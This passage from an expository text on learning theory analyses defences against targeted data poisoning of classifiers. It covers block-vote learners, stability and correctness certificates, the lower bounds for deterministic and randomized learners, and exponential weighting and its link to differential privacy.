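The vote's guarantee depends on η and d in the same way as the lower bound of ηd/32, but its constant factor is much larger. In the example with 490 blocks, the vote guarantees a targeted risk of at most 9.7 percent, while the lower bound only rules out guarantees below 0.016 percent. Hanneke and colleagues leave closing this gap as an open problem.

Some of the gap comes from Markov's inequality, which allows for the worst possible pattern of mistakes. If the voters erred independently, each with probability 3.5 percent, 175 of 490 would almost never be wrong about the same instance. But they may all tend to err on the same instances. Nearly all of them can misclassify an instance too rare to appear in most blocks.

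This happens in the earlier example of fifty little-reviewed products, each with 80 of the 100,000 reviews, and an adversary who can replace 100 reviews. The learner now has 700 blocks of about 143 reviews. Suppose each voter votes "good" on any product that has no reviews in its block. The 80 reviews of a bad product are in at most 80 blocks, so it gets at least 620 "good" votes, and the result is wrong even without an attack. The good products are all safe, because the adversary can change at most 100 of the 700 votes.

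If a fair coin decides whether each product is good, the voting learner has an average targeted risk of 2 percent, the lowest any learner can achieve. A learner that takes the simple majority of each product's reviews has a targeted risk of 4 percent, but it makes no mistakes on clean data, while the voting learner is wrong 2 percent of the time whether or not anyone attacks. The voting learner protects the good products by ignoring the evidence about rare products, both true and false. If all fifty products are bad, its targeted risk is also 4 percent.

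The general bound is nearly useless here because, with d = 51, it guarantees only that the targeted risk is at most 99 percent. For a useful guarantee, ηd has to be well below 1/20. Even with d = 5, guaranteeing a targeted risk of at most 1 percent requires that the adversary corrupt no more than about one example in 10,000.

### Choosing the size of the blocks

Larger blocks make each voter more accurate but leave fewer voters, so the adversary can reach a larger share of them. If the learner uses cηn blocks instead of 7ηn, the adversary can reach a share 1/c, and each voter has an error of at most cηd. The vote fails only if at least ½ − 1/c of the voters would be wrong on clean data, so

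$$\text{targeted risk}\ \le\ \frac{c\,\eta d}{\frac12-\frac1c}\ =\ \frac{2c^2}{c-2}\,\eta d$$

The bound is smallest at c = 4, where it equals 16ηd, so the 7 in the published algorithm is not the best choice for this bound. The table shows the effect for 70,000 examples, 70 corruptions and d = 5.

| Blocks | Examples per block | Blocks within the adversary's reach | Error of one voter on clean data (at most) | Voters that must be wrong without an attack | Targeted risk (at most) |
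|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 455 | 45% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 24% |
| 280 | 250 | 25% | 2.0% | 25% | 8.0% |
| 490 | 143 | 14% | 3.5% | 36% | 9.7% |
| 1,400 | 50 | 5% | 9.8% | 45% | 22% |
| 2,214 | 32 | 3% | 15% | 47% | 33% |

The last row uses √(bn) blocks, as Gao and colleagues do. With 140 blocks or fewer, the adversary can corrupt half of the voters, so there is no guarantee.

Small blocks lower accuracy on clean data. A single one-inclusion learner trained on all 70,000 clean examples would have an error of at most 0.007 percent. The same kind of count guarantees only that the vote of 490 has an error of at most 6.9 percent.

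The trade-off suggests a limit on every possible defence, not only on votes. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict a given instance accurately, no defence trained on n examples can tolerate more than the order of n/m corruptions. A vote over blocks of m examples has n/m voters and survives the corruption of a constant fraction of them. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient base learner is optimal up to a constant factor. A base learner that needs less data would then allow smaller blocks and tolerate more corruption.

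The conjecture is a theorem in some cases. The simplest is pure memorization, where each of M equally likely instances has its own unrelated label. A learner needs on the order of M examples before it is likely to have seen the test instance, and an adversary who can change one example in M can replace every copy of that instance. Wang and colleagues also prove the conjecture for classes whose instances follow normal distributions.

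Their more general argument starts with two distributions that require different labels for the test instance. If the distributions differ by Δ in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event), an adversary can make samples from one look like samples from the other by changing a share Δ of the examples on average. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell the two distributions apart, but it may need many more. For example, two coins that land heads 50 and 51 percent of the time differ by Δ = 0.01, and distinguishing them takes on the order of 10,000 tosses, far more than 1/Δ = 100. The argument therefore supports the conjecture without proving it in general.

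This conjecture is about a single instance, whereas the ηd bound is about a random instance under the worst distribution. If a learner can get an instance right after ten examples, a vote over blocks of ten could tolerate far more corruption on that instance than the general bound suggests. But the learner must use one block size for all instances unless it runs several votes.

### Certificates from the vote count

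The margin of a vote also indicates how hard the result would be to change. Suppose that 400 of the 490 voters label an instance 1 and 90 label it 0. Each replaced example lies in one block, so it can change at most one vote. Even if 154 votes switch from 1 to 0, label 1 still wins by 246 votes to 244. A tie requires 155 changes, so the learner can issue a *stability certificate* of 154 with this prediction.

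In general, the certificate is the largest whole number below half the margin. It holds for any base learner and requires no assumptions about the data distribution or the hypothesis class. The learner calculates it from the received data, which may already be corrupted. If the adversary replaced at most 154 examples, the clean sample is within 154 replacements of the received one, so training on the clean sample would have produced the same label. The user can interpret the certificate this way without knowing η.

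For other learners, finding exactly how many replacements a prediction can withstand may mean searching an unlimited set of possible samples. Counting votes takes almost no time, but the number it gives can be too low, because one replaced example may not be enough to change a block's vote. The number of blocks also limits the certificate. Even a unanimous vote of 490 blocks certifies only 244 replacements, or 0.35 percent of the data.

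By Markov's inequality, at least 79 percent of instances have fewer than one sixth of the voters wrong on clean data. For each of these instances, at most 81 votes are wrong before an attack, and the adversary's budget of 70 can raise that to at most 151. The vote then favours the correct label by at least 339 to 151, which gives a certificate of at least 93. This exceeds the budget, so the learner outputs the correct label for these instances and also certifies that the adversary hasn't changed it.

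A stability certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. If a classifier always outputs 0, every prediction can have a valid certificate of 70,000, right or wrong, because replacing the entire training set wouldn't change any of them.

A useful learner can also issue a high certificate for a wrong label. In the review example, at least 620 of the 700 voters label a bad product good, so the learner certifies this wrong label against at least 269 replacements. Unlike a stability certificate, a correctness certificate must rely on the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect.

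Gao and colleagues combine stability and accuracy in a measure they call certified correctness, the probability that the prediction is correct and comes with a certificate of at least b. They prove that their voting learner brings this probability as close to 1 as desired if b is a vanishing share of n. Their subsample learner tolerates the same budgets but provides no certificates, because it trains only one rule and so has no vote margin.

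### Keeping to rules from the class

To obtain a proper learner, Hanneke and colleagues replace the vote with a single rule from the class, chosen to agree with the vote wherever the voters are nearly unanimous. Whether such a rule exists depends on the class's *projection number*.

Let any finite collection of rules from the class vote, and keep only the instances on which fewer than one q-th of the rules disagree with the majority. The projection number is the smallest q, starting from 2, for which some rule in the class always agrees with the majority on all the instances kept. Bousquet and colleagues work it out for several classes:

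- For thresholds it is 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is simply the median threshold.
- For intervals it is 3. If the intervals from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 0 to 3 vote, every number between 0 and 3 has one dissenter out of three, which is too many. Only the numbers outside this range remain, and all three intervals label them 0.
- If each rule labels exactly one whole number 1, it is infinite. Any three or more different rules have a majority that labels everything 0, which no rule in the class does. Adding the rule that labels everything 0 reduces the projection number to 2.

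Linear separators in a space of d − 1 dimensions have VC dimension d and projection number d + 1. The proof uses the geometric fact that if no plane separates two finite sets of points in this space, then no plane separates some subset of at most d + 1 of those points. Suppose that no plane separated the instances that a nearly unanimous majority labels 1 from those that it labels 0. Then some set of at most d + 1 of these instances couldn't be separated either. But on each instance in that set, fewer than one in d + 1 of the voters disagrees with the majority, so at least one voter agrees with the majority on all of them. That voter is a linear separator, so it separates the set, which is a contradiction.

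The proper learner of Hanneke and colleagues cuts the sample into about 5qηn blocks, trains a support vector machine on each, and outputs a linear separator that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/(2q) of the voters dissent. The definition of q guarantees that this separator exists, although finding it may take additional computation. The bound on its targeted risk follows the same steps as before:

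1. The adversary can reach at most about 1/(5q) of the blocks, which the proof rounds up to 1/(4q).
2. If fewer than 1/(4q) of the voters are wrong about x on clean data, fewer than 1/(2q) are wrong after the attack, and the separator labels x correctly.
3. Each block has about 1/(5qη) examples, so a voter's error on clean data is at most 5qηd.
4. By Markov's inequality, the targeted risk is at most 4q × 5qηd = 20q²ηd.

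The projection number q enters the bound twice, because the vote now has to be nearly unanimous instead of a majority, and the blocks have to be smaller so that the adversary can reach only a small share of them. Hanneke and colleagues take q = d for linear separators and obtain 20ηd³. With q = d + 1, the value Bousquet and colleagues give, the bound is slightly larger but still of order ηd³. A tighter count of the votes would lower the constant from 20 to 4 without changing the power of d.

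The difference is large even when d = 5. The improper vote can guarantee a targeted risk of 10 percent with up to about one corrupted example in 980, while the bound for the proper learner, with q = 6, guarantees it only up to one in 36,000. Hanneke and colleagues leave the correct dependence on d open. The only general lower bound is linear in d, and it applies to improper learners too. The cubic bound still seems to be the best known for deterministic proper learners of linear separators on arbitrary distributions.

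Proper learners can do much better under milder conditions. If the adversary doesn't know the learner's random choices, a support vector machine trained on a random subsample is proper and has a targeted risk of at most about 2√(ηd). For d = 5 and η = 0.001, this bound is the 14 percent calculated earlier, whereas the cubic bound exceeds 100 percent. If the instances are spread evenly over a sphere, the earlier bound of about 5√d·η applies to a proper learner of half-spaces and gives 1.1 percent for the same values.

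## Targeted poisoning when no rule in the class is perfect

The block vote works because nearly all voters trained on clean data agree on the correct label. In the agnostic setting they may not agree, because identical instances can have different labels. If half of the applicants with a certain file repay their loans and half don't, clean voters may split almost evenly on that file, so that an adversary needs to change only a few votes to flip the result.

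Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is an agnostic problem on which a tiny share of corrupted examples pushes the targeted risk close to 100 percent. They left open whether randomness could help. Chornomaz and colleagues showed at NeurIPS 2025 that it can. A randomized learner can keep its excess error (the amount by which its targeted risk exceeds OPT) to the order of √(ηd), up to a logarithmic factor, and no learner can do better.

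### The poisoned coin

Both results start from the smallest agnostic problem, with one instance and two rules. One rule labels the instance 0 and the other labels it 1, so a training sample is a series of coin tosses.

1. The adversary chooses the coin's bias p, the probability that a toss shows 1.
2. The coin produces n training tosses and one test toss.
3. The adversary sees all of them and changes up to ηn of the training tosses.
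4. The learner sees the altered training tosses and predicts the test toss.

A learner that knew p would predict the more likely result and be wrong with probability OPT, the smaller of p and 1 − p. With enough clean tosses, a learner that predicts the majority result does almost as well.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times and an adversary may change 200 of the results. The number of 1s is almost always between 4,800 and 5,200. If the test toss is 1, the adversary changes just enough 1s to 0s to make 0 the majority, and if it is 0, the adversary does the reverse. This works on more than 99.99 percent of samples, so the learner is almost always wrong, while random guessing would be right half the time. In the realizable setting, p is 0 or 1, and the same attack would need about 5,000 changes.

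More data makes the attack more effective if η stays the same, because the attacker's budget grows like n while the majority's typical margin grows only like √n. With a million tosses, 2,000 changes are as effective as 200 were before, though they are only 0.2 percent of the data.

The attack depends on knowing the test toss. An adversary who altered the data without knowing it could reverse the majority only for a coin whose bias is within about η of one half, and the wrong prediction would then add at most about 2η to the error. In the loan example, the model assumes the adversary knows whether the applicant will repay. A real applicant who only wants approval could force the bank's program to approve the loan, but this would be an error only if the applicant later defaulted. The applicant would still control the decision, so the learner's predictions are unstable even where the attack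 adds little error.

### Why every deterministic learner fails

Instead of predicting the majority, a learner could predict 1 only if at least 60 percent of the tosses are 1s, or give the early tosses more weight. Hanneke and colleagues showed that the attack works against every deterministic strategy. Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p.

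1. If the learner predicts 1 after seeing only 0s, it is always wrong about a coin that never shows 1, so the adversary chooses that coin and changes nothing. The same goes for a learner that predicts 0 after seeing only 1s. For any other learner, α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1.
2. The function α is a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps. It must therefore equal one half at some bias q, where clean samples are equally likely to lead to either prediction.
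3. By Talagrand's theorem, which Mahloujifar and colleagues used for attacks with correctly labelled examples, almost every sample from that coin is within a small multiple of √n changes of a sample that leads to the prediction the adversary wants.

An adversary who can change 300 of 10,000 tosses, or 3 percent, can make any deterministic learner wrong on all but at most about 0.025 percent of samples.

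The published theorem sounds milder. It gives a lower bound of 2·OPT plus a term that grows with the budget, but the attack behind it is the same. Suppose that q is at most one half and that the adversary has an additional budget of sn changes. It can choose a coin with bias q − s, so that OPT is at most ½ − s. It then turns randomly chosen 0s into 1s until the tosses look as if they came from a coin with bias q, and uses about √n more changes, up to a logarithmic factor, to force the wrong prediction. The error is close to 1, while 2·OPT is at most 1 − 2s, so

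$$\text{error}\ \ge\ 2\cdot\text{OPT}+2s-O(1/n)$$

Against the majority learner with s = 5 percent, the adversary chooses a coin that comes up 1 on 45 percent of tosses. OPT is then 45 percent, but the learner's error is close to 100 percent.

The factor of 2 also appears in problems where most labels are predictable. Suppose one instance makes up 10 percent of the distribution and has fair-coin labels, while all other labels are certain. OPT is then 5 percent. A learner that takes the majority label for each instance has a targeted risk of almost 10 percent, because the adversary can make it wrong whenever the uncertain instance comes up. A deterministic learner therefore can't guarantee a targeted risk of OPT plus a term that goes to zero with η.

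It can guarantee a multiple of OPT. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for some constant C, a deterministic learner achieves

$$\text{targeted risk}\ \le\ C\cdot\text{OPT}+O(\eta d)$$

on every distribution. The learner is the block vote again, with a base learner whose error after m clean examples is at most a constant times OPT + d/m. The vote's targeted risk is at most six times the error of a single voter. A simpler approach would be to treat every example that contradicts the best rule as corrupted and apply the realizable theorem with a budget of η + OPT, but that bound is of order d(η + OPT), which multiplies OPT by the VC dimension.

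The best possible C is unknown, but it is at least 2. Smaller blocks lower the factor that comes from counting votes. With cηn blocks, the targeted risk is at most 2c/(c − 2) times the error of one voter, or 2.1 times for c = 42. If each voter picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, its error exceeds OPT by the order of √(cηd), so with c = 42 the vote has a targeted risk of at most about 2.1·OPT plus a term of order √(ηd). It is not known whether a factor near 2 is possible with an added term of only ηd.

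### Majority vote on a random handful of tosses

A randomized learner can avoid a sharp switching point. Suppose η = 1 percent and the learner predicts the majority of 101 tosses drawn at random from a very large sample. The adversary doesn't know which tosses the learner will draw, so on average it corrupts only about one of them. The number of 1s among 101 tosses of a fair coin typically varies by about five in either direction, so a single changed toss seldom decides the result.

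If the coin is fair and the test toss is 1, the adversary can lower the share of 1s in the full sample from 50 to 49 percent. This lowers the learner's probability of predicting 1 from 50 to 42 percent. Its error is therefore 58 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent for a learner that predicts the majority value of all the tosses. For other biases too, the excess error stays below about 9 percentage points.

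The learner gives up some accuracy for this protection. Even without poisoning, the majority of 101 tosses of a coin with a 54 percent bias is sometimes wrong, which adds about 1.7 points to the error. In general, taking the majority of about 1/η tosses gives an excess error of order √η, because the sampling error and the adversary's influence are both of that order. If the adversary's share η falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the excess error falls tenfold, to just under one point.

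Randomness matters far more here than under nasty noise, where Blanc's randomized predictions lower the best average error only from 2η to 3η/2.

### Why no learner beats the square root

Any learner for the coin problem has to respond to the data, and the adversary can exploit that response. Let F(p) be the probability that a possibly randomized learner predicts 1 after clean tosses of a coin with bias p. When the true bias is p, the adversary makes the tosses look as if the bias were p − η if the test toss is 1, and p + η if it is 0. This raises the error above OPT by at least half of F(p + η) − F(p − η), and by exactly that much for a fair coin.

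A learner could keep F almost flat, but then it would ignore the evidence and make errors on coins that are clearly biased. With η = 1 percent, Chornomaz and colleagues' construction can use eleven biases:

- nine biases spaced 2 points apart, from 42 to 58 percent, at which the adversary shifts the apparent bias by one point in either direction;
- two outer biases, 41 and 59 percent, at which the adversary does nothing.

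The nine shifts cover the range from 41 to 59 percent without gaps or overlaps. If F rises from 0 to 1 over this range, the nine rises add up to 1, and the average excess error at these biases is at least 1/18, or 5.6 percent. If F doesn't rise at all, the adversary gains nothing at the nine biases, but the average excess error at the two outer biases is 9 percent. If the adversary chooses an outer bias with probability one half, and otherwise one of the nine, the average excess error is at least 2.8 percent for any F.

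For general η, the outer biases lie about √η from one half, and the range between them contains about 1/√η shifts of width 2η. If a learner distinguishes the outer biases, its prediction must change by about √η over at least one of these shifts. Otherwise, it has an excess error of about √η at the outer biases.

The calculation uses an "oblivious" adversary, who changes the distribution before the tosses. An adversary who alters the sample itself can imitate this by changing each toss independently with a suitable probability. The number of changes then varies, so the proof shifts the bias by only η/2, which makes it very unlikely that the changes exceed the budget of ηn. The proof doesn't use the harder converse, which Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024).

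A class of VC dimension d has d instances that its rules can label in every possible way, so each instance can act as a separate coin with its own bias. If the instances are equally likely, an adversary who concentrates on the target coin can alter a share ηd of its tosses, as in the realizable setting. The √η for a single coin then becomes √(ηd).

The argument for one coin doesn't extend to d coins if the adversary gives every coin the same bias. Suppose each coin shows 1 in 52 percent of tosses. The adversary can't alter most of the tosses, so the learner can pool them to find the common bias, ignore the target coin's own tosses and predict 1. Its error is then 48 percent, which is OPT. Other fixed patterns of biases could also let the learner infer the target coin's bias from the other coins.

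Chornomaz and colleagues therefore have the adversary draw each coin's bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner, like the one over eleven biases. The other coins then give no information about the target coin, so the average excess error is as large as for a single coin with budget ηd. Because this is an average over the random biases, for each learner at least one fixed choice of biases gives an excess error at least that large. For η < 1/d and large enough n, the excess error is at least √(ηd)/36.

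### Choosing a rule by exponential weights

Training on a random subsample worked for the coin because a majority is hard to overturn. Other learners may change their output when a single example changes, so their subsample must contain no corrupted examples. If a subsample of k examples is clean, the rule that makes the fewest errors on it has an excess error of order √(d/k). The subsample contains a corrupted example with probability up to kη. Choosing k to balance these two quantities gives an excess error of order (ηd)^(1/3). When ηd is one in a million, this is 1 percent, while √(ηd) would be 0.1 percent.

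To reach the square root, Chornomaz and colleagues use the whole sample but choose the rule at random. Suppose that the class has m rules, and let L(h) be the fraction of the received examples on which rule h is wrong. The learner picks h with probability

$$\Pr[h]\ =\ \frac{e^{-tL(h)}}{W},\qquad W=\sum_{g}e^{-tL(g)}$$

where the sum runs over all m rules. The number t controls how strongly the learner prefers rules with few mistakes. At t = 0 it picks any rule with equal probability, so its predictions are perfectly stable but ignore the data. As t grows, it comes close to always picking the rule with the fewest disagreements, which is accurate on clean data but unstable.

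The loss in accuracy is at most (log m)/t, by a short calculation. The average of e^(tL(h)) over the learner's random choice is exactly m/W, because the exponentials cancel. W is at least e^(−t·min L), the weight of the best rule. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so

$$e^{\,t\cdot\mathbb{E}[L(h)]}\ \le\ \frac{m}{W}\ \le\ m\,e^{\,t\cdot\min L}$$

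Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average loss of the chosen rule is at most min L + (log m)/t.

To bound stability, suppose the adversary changes ηn examples. Each rule's loss changes by at most η, so its weight changes by a factor of at most e^(tη). W changes by at most the same factor, so each rule's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). The probability that the learner predicts 1 on a given instance therefore changes by at most 2tη. The published proof gives a looser bound of 4tη. The table shows both bounds for 1,000 rules and an adversary who can corrupt one example in 10,000.

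| t | Loss in accuracy (at most) | Change the adversary can cause (at most) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8% | 1.0% | 14.8% |
| 186 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 263 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 20% | 20.7% |

Chornomaz and colleagues set t = √((log m)/η), which is 263 here. Both error terms are then of order √(η log m). With this t, a rule whose loss is one percentage point above the best has about 7 percent of the best rule's weight, and a rule 5 points above has about two millionths. The difference between a rule's loss on the sample and its error on new instances adds a third term of order √((log m)/n), which goes to zero as n grows and is no larger than the other two once n ≥ 1/η.

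### The link to differential privacy

This way of choosing a rule, called the exponential mechanism, is a standard tool of differential privacy. A learner is ε-differentially private if changing one person's example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The definition is meant to prevent outsiders from inferring a particular person's data. An adversary who controls a few examples also has little influence over a learner whose output hardly depends on any one of them.

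Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much protection differential privacy gives. If a private learner gives the target the correct label with probability 90 percent, an adversary who changes k examples can't bring this probability below 90 percent times e^(−kε). With ε = 0.1, seven changes can at most roughly halve it, but with 50 changes the guaranteed minimum is only 0.6 percent. Their attacks also succeeded when they could alter enough examples, though they did less damage than the theory allows.

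Protecting against changes to a fixed share of the data therefore requires a smaller ε as the sample grows. Exponential weighting reduces ε automatically, because changing one of n examples shifts each loss by at most 1/n, which gives ε = 2t/n. With a million examples and t = 263, ε is about 0.0005, and changing 100 examples can alter each rule's probability by about 5 percent of its value.

Defending against targeted poisoning requires less than privacy does, because only the prediction on each instance has to be stable. A private learner must hide its training data from someone who sees the whole classifier, and no finite sample is enough to learn even thresholds on a line this way, although they have VC dimension 1.

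### From finitely many rules to infinite classes

Most classes contain infinitely many rules, so log m is infinite. The learner therefore uses part of its data to select a finite list of representative rules, called a cover, and applies exponential weighting to that list:

1. Split the sample into two halves, and draw about ½√(d/η) examples at random from one half.
2. Put two rules in the same group if they give the same labels to all the instances drawn, and keep one rule from each group.
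3. Choose among the remaining rules by exponential weights, using their losses on the other half of the sample.

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a subsample of k examples gives at most (ek/d)^d groups, so the logarithm of the number of remaining rules is at most about d, up to a logarithmic factor. Two rules that agree on all k instances differ, on average over the draw, on at most about a d/k share of new instances, again up to a logarithmic factor. Some remaining rule is therefore nearly as good as the best rule in the class.

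The size of the subsample matters because a corrupted example in it could change the whole list. The list only needs to include a rule close to the best one, and about √(d/η) examples are enough for that. The chance that any of them is corrupted is of order √(ηd), and the total excess error is then of the same order, up to a logarithmic factor. The usual argument would instead estimate every rule's error to within √(ηd), which takes about 1/η examples, and a random draw of that size contains one corrupted example on average.

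Dagan and Feldman (2019) had already described a very similar algorithm in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*. It also applies the exponential mechanism to a cover built from a random subsample. They wanted predictions that are uniformly stable, meaning that changing one example changes the probability of any prediction by at most some γ. Their learner reaches an excess error of a with about d/(aγ) + d/a² examples, up to logarithmic factors. They noted that this stability gives some protection against targeted poisoning, but did not calculate a rate for a fixed share of corrupted data.

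Their theorem implies the rate √(ηd). An adversary who changes ηn examples can shift a prediction's probability by at most γηn. Setting this bound equal to a gives γ = a/(ηn). The requirement n ≈ d/(aγ) then becomes n ≈ dηn/a², so a ≈ √(ηd).

Uniform stability is a stricter requirement than protection against targeted attacks, because it must hold for every instance and every possible sample. Dagan and Feldman proved that uniform stability requires about d/(aγ) examples even in the realizable setting, so methods that rely on it can't improve on √(ηd) there. The block vote reaches ηd in that setting because its predictions need to be stable only on most instances and for typical samples.

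Exponential weighting is a proper learner, but it is impractical if it has to go through the whole list. The theorem limits its error but not its computing time. For d = 5 and one corrupted example in a million, the subsample has about 1,100 examples, and the bound allows about 80 trillion groups of rules.

When OPT is very small, the deterministic guarantee of C·OPT + O(ηd) can be better than OPT plus a term of order √(ηd). If OPT is zero, the deterministic guarantee becomes O(ηd), the realizable rate. The lower bound of √(ηd)/36 doesn't contradict this, because its proof uses coins with biases near one half, which makes OPT close to 50 percent.

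### An adversary who sees the random bits

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the guarantee of order √(ηd) still holds when the adversary sees the learner's random bits. This is not obvious, because such an adversary seems to face a deterministic learner, and every deterministic learner fails on some coin. The proof uses the conversion described earlier, in which a single random number r is the threshold for the original learner's probability of predicting 1.

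The guarantee still holds because the adversary must choose the distribution before the learner draws r. Each value of r gives a deterministic learner with its own switching point, and a given coin is dangerous only when r puts the switching point near the coin's bias.

In the example with 101 tosses of a fair coin and η = 1 percent, the adversary can move the original learner's probability of predicting 1 anywhere between 42 and 58 percent. If r falls in this range, which happens 16 percent of the time, the adversary can force either answer, so the learner is always wrong. For any other r, no permitted corruption changes the prediction, and the learner is wrong half the time. The total error is 16 percent plus half of 84 percent, or 58 percent, the same as when the adversary couldn't see the random bits.

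If the adversary saw r before choosing the coin, it could pick a bias at the switching point and, with enough data, bring the error close to 100 percent. The distribution therefore must not depend on the random bits, though the bits don't have to stay secret. The converted learner is also no longer proper. It may apply different rules from the list to different instances, so the resulting classifier may not belong to the class.

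### More data does not remove the excess error

A lower bound in the PAC model usually allows a different distribution for each sample size. For example, the distribution might include instances so rare that a sample of that size is unlikely to contain them. With a fixed distribution, the learner might still overcome the difficulty by collecting more data.

Chornomaz and colleagues ruled this out for targeted poisoning. For every learner, there is one fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of order √(ηd) at infinitely many sample sizes. The proof relies on the hard biases not depending on n. The coin example uses the same eleven biases at every sample size, and at each size at least one of them is bad for the learner. Since there are infinitely many sample sizes and only eleven biases, at least one bias must be bad infinitely often. With d coins there are more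 combinations of biases, but still finitely many, so the same argument applies.

The theorem doesn't rule out a learner doing better at other sample sizes, and different learners may have different bad distributions. A good learner's excess error would go to zero on every distribution if there were no adversary, but with one it can't stay below the order of √(ηd) unless the adversary's share of the data falls.

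### How large the constants are

The explicit version of Chornomaz and colleagues' upper bound applies when η < 1/(4d) and n ≥ 1/η:

$$\text{excess error}\ \le\ 36\sqrt{\eta d}\;\log\frac{e}{\eta d}$$

An error probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when its right-hand side is below 1. This requires ηd to be below about 4.3 in a million. For d = 5, the adversary may corrupt no more than about one example in 1.2 million. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 10 percent for the same class lowers this limit to about one in 225 million.

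The formula therefore describes how the error scales but is of little use for choosing a learner or judging a real system. Cutting the corruption to a quarter roughly halves the excess error, and quadrupling the VC dimension roughly doubles it. Much of the bound's size comes from the proof for infinite classes. For 1,000 rules, with one corrupted example in 10,000, the direct calculation limited the excess error to 7.9 percent, apart from sampling error. The lower bound is just as loose. With ηd = 1 percent, √(ηd)/36 rules out only guarantees below 0.28 percent.

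## Guaranteeing that a prediction is correct

The guarantees so far limit the share of instances that an adversary can attack, but they don't tell a user whether a particular prediction is right. A stability certificate doesn't either, because a wrong label can be just as stable as a correct one. Balcan and colleagues designed a learner that issues a *correctness certificate* with each prediction. For an instance x, it outputs a label y and a level η, and y is correct if

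- the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class, and
- the adversary corrupted at most a fraction η of the training examples.

The guarantee holds even if the adversary aimed every corruption at x. Balcan and colleagues call such a learner *robustly reliable*. It may also abstain by outputting a negative level, which carries no guarantee. A learner that always abstains satisfies the definition, so a useful one must also certify many instances at a high level.

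Suppose a product in the earlier review example has 60 good reviews and 20 bad ones, and the reviews of every other product are unanimous. Honest reviewers always agree about a product, so if this one is bad, all 60 good reviews are false. The learner can label it good and certify that the label is correct if at most 59 reviews are false. A majority vote's stability certificate would cover only 19 changed reviews, because replacing 20 good reviews with bad ones produces a tie. The correctness certificate is larger because it uses the assumption that honest reviewers agree.

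### Predicting only where all possible rules agree

For each level η, the learner considers all rules in the class that disagree with at most a fraction η of the received sample S′. If they all give x the same label y, it can output y with level η. It reports the largest level for which this works. The proof that y is correct takes two lines:

1. The true rule agrees with every clean example. If the adversary corrupted at most ηn examples, the true rule disagrees with at most ηn examples in S′, so it is one of the rules considered.
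2. All of these rules label x as y, so the true rule does too.

This argument doesn't use probability, and it holds regardless of how the clean instances were chosen or what the adversary knew. The learner doesn't need to know the corruption budget, because users can compare the reported level with the amount of corruption they think possible.

The learner needs only two numbers, even if there are infinitely many rules to consider. Let k₀ be the smallest number of disagreements with S′ among rules that label x as 0, and let k₁ be the smallest number among rules that label x as 1. The learner outputs the label with the smaller number. Its certificate, counted in examples, is the larger number minus one, because every rule with that many disagreements or fewer gives x the same label. If k₀ = k₁, the learner abstains.

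An ordinary program that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on a training set can compute both numbers. To find k₁, the learner adds n + 1 copies of (x, 1) to the n training examples and refits. Any rule that labels x as 0 now makes at least n + 1 mistakes, while any rule that labels x as 1 makes at most n, so the program returns the best rule that labels x as 1. To find the other number, the learner repeats this with copies of (x, 0).

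In the earlier threshold example, there are 10,000 evenly spread examples and the true threshold is 0.5. If nobody has tampered with the data, k₁ is 0 for x = 0.52, because the true rule gives x the label 1 and fits every example. A rule that gives x the label 0 has its threshold above 0.52, so it mislabels the roughly 200 examples between 0.5 and 0.52. The learner therefore outputs the label 1 and certifies it against up to 199 corruptions, just under 2 percent of the data.

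### What an attacker can still do

An adversary with budget η can't make this learner certify a wrong label at level η, but it can lower the level of a correct one. Suppose a user of the threshold classifier trusts only predictions with a level of at least 1 percent. If the adversary reverses the labels of the 100 examples between 0.51 and 0.52, k₀ and k₁ are both about 100, and the learner abstains on x = 0.52. On untampered data, the learner certifies every instance outside the strip from 0.49 to 0.51. An adversary who targets one instance at a time can force it to abstain anywhere from 0.48 to 0.52, which exposes another 2 percent of instances.

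Some attackers only need to force an abstention. For example, if a recommendation engine lists only products with a certified label, a seller can keep a competitor's product off the list this way.

In general, an instance x keeps a certificate of η under every permitted attack if all rules that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample give it the same label. Balcan and colleagues proved that no robustly reliable learner can do better, for any class, any sample and any η. If a rule within this distance labels x differently from the true rule, the relabelling attack described earlier produces a sample that could have come from either rule with at most ηn corruptions, so a certificate for either label would be false in one of the two cases. With enough data, allowing the learner to issue false certificates on 1 percent of samples raises the average share of certified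 instances by at most about two percentage points.

Users don't know the true rule, so they can't compute this region exactly, but they can find part of it. If every rule that disagrees with at most a fraction 3η of the received sample gives an instance the same label, that instance keeps its certificate of η under every attack. Balcan and colleagues suggest using this test to decide whether a system is ready for use, for example in federated learning, where many machines hold parts of the training data and an adversary may control some of them.

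### How geometry sets the size of the uncertified region

How many instances the learner can certify depends on how widely the rules close to the true one disagree. The *disagreement coefficient* θ, a measure from research on active learning, captures this. For a distance r, take all rules that differ from the true rule on instances with total probability at most r, and find the probability of their region of disagreement. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this probability to r, for all r above some minimum r₀:

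$$\theta=\sup_{r>r_0}\frac{\Pr[\text{rules within distance } r \text{ disagree about } x]}{r}$$

With enough data, an adversary with budget η can prevent certificates on at most about a share 2ηθ of instances.

Threshold rules within distance r of the true rule have thresholds at most r above or below the true threshold, so they disagree on a strip of width 2r. This gives θ = 2 and an uncertified share of 4η, which matches the strip from 0.48 to 0.52.

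For intervals, the coefficient θ depends on the true rule. If the true interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6, rules close to it can differ from it only near its two endpoints, so θ = 4. But if the true interval is empty, every interval of length r is within distance r of it, wherever that interval lies. The region of disagreement then covers the whole line, θ is 1/r₀, and the learner must abstain everywhere.

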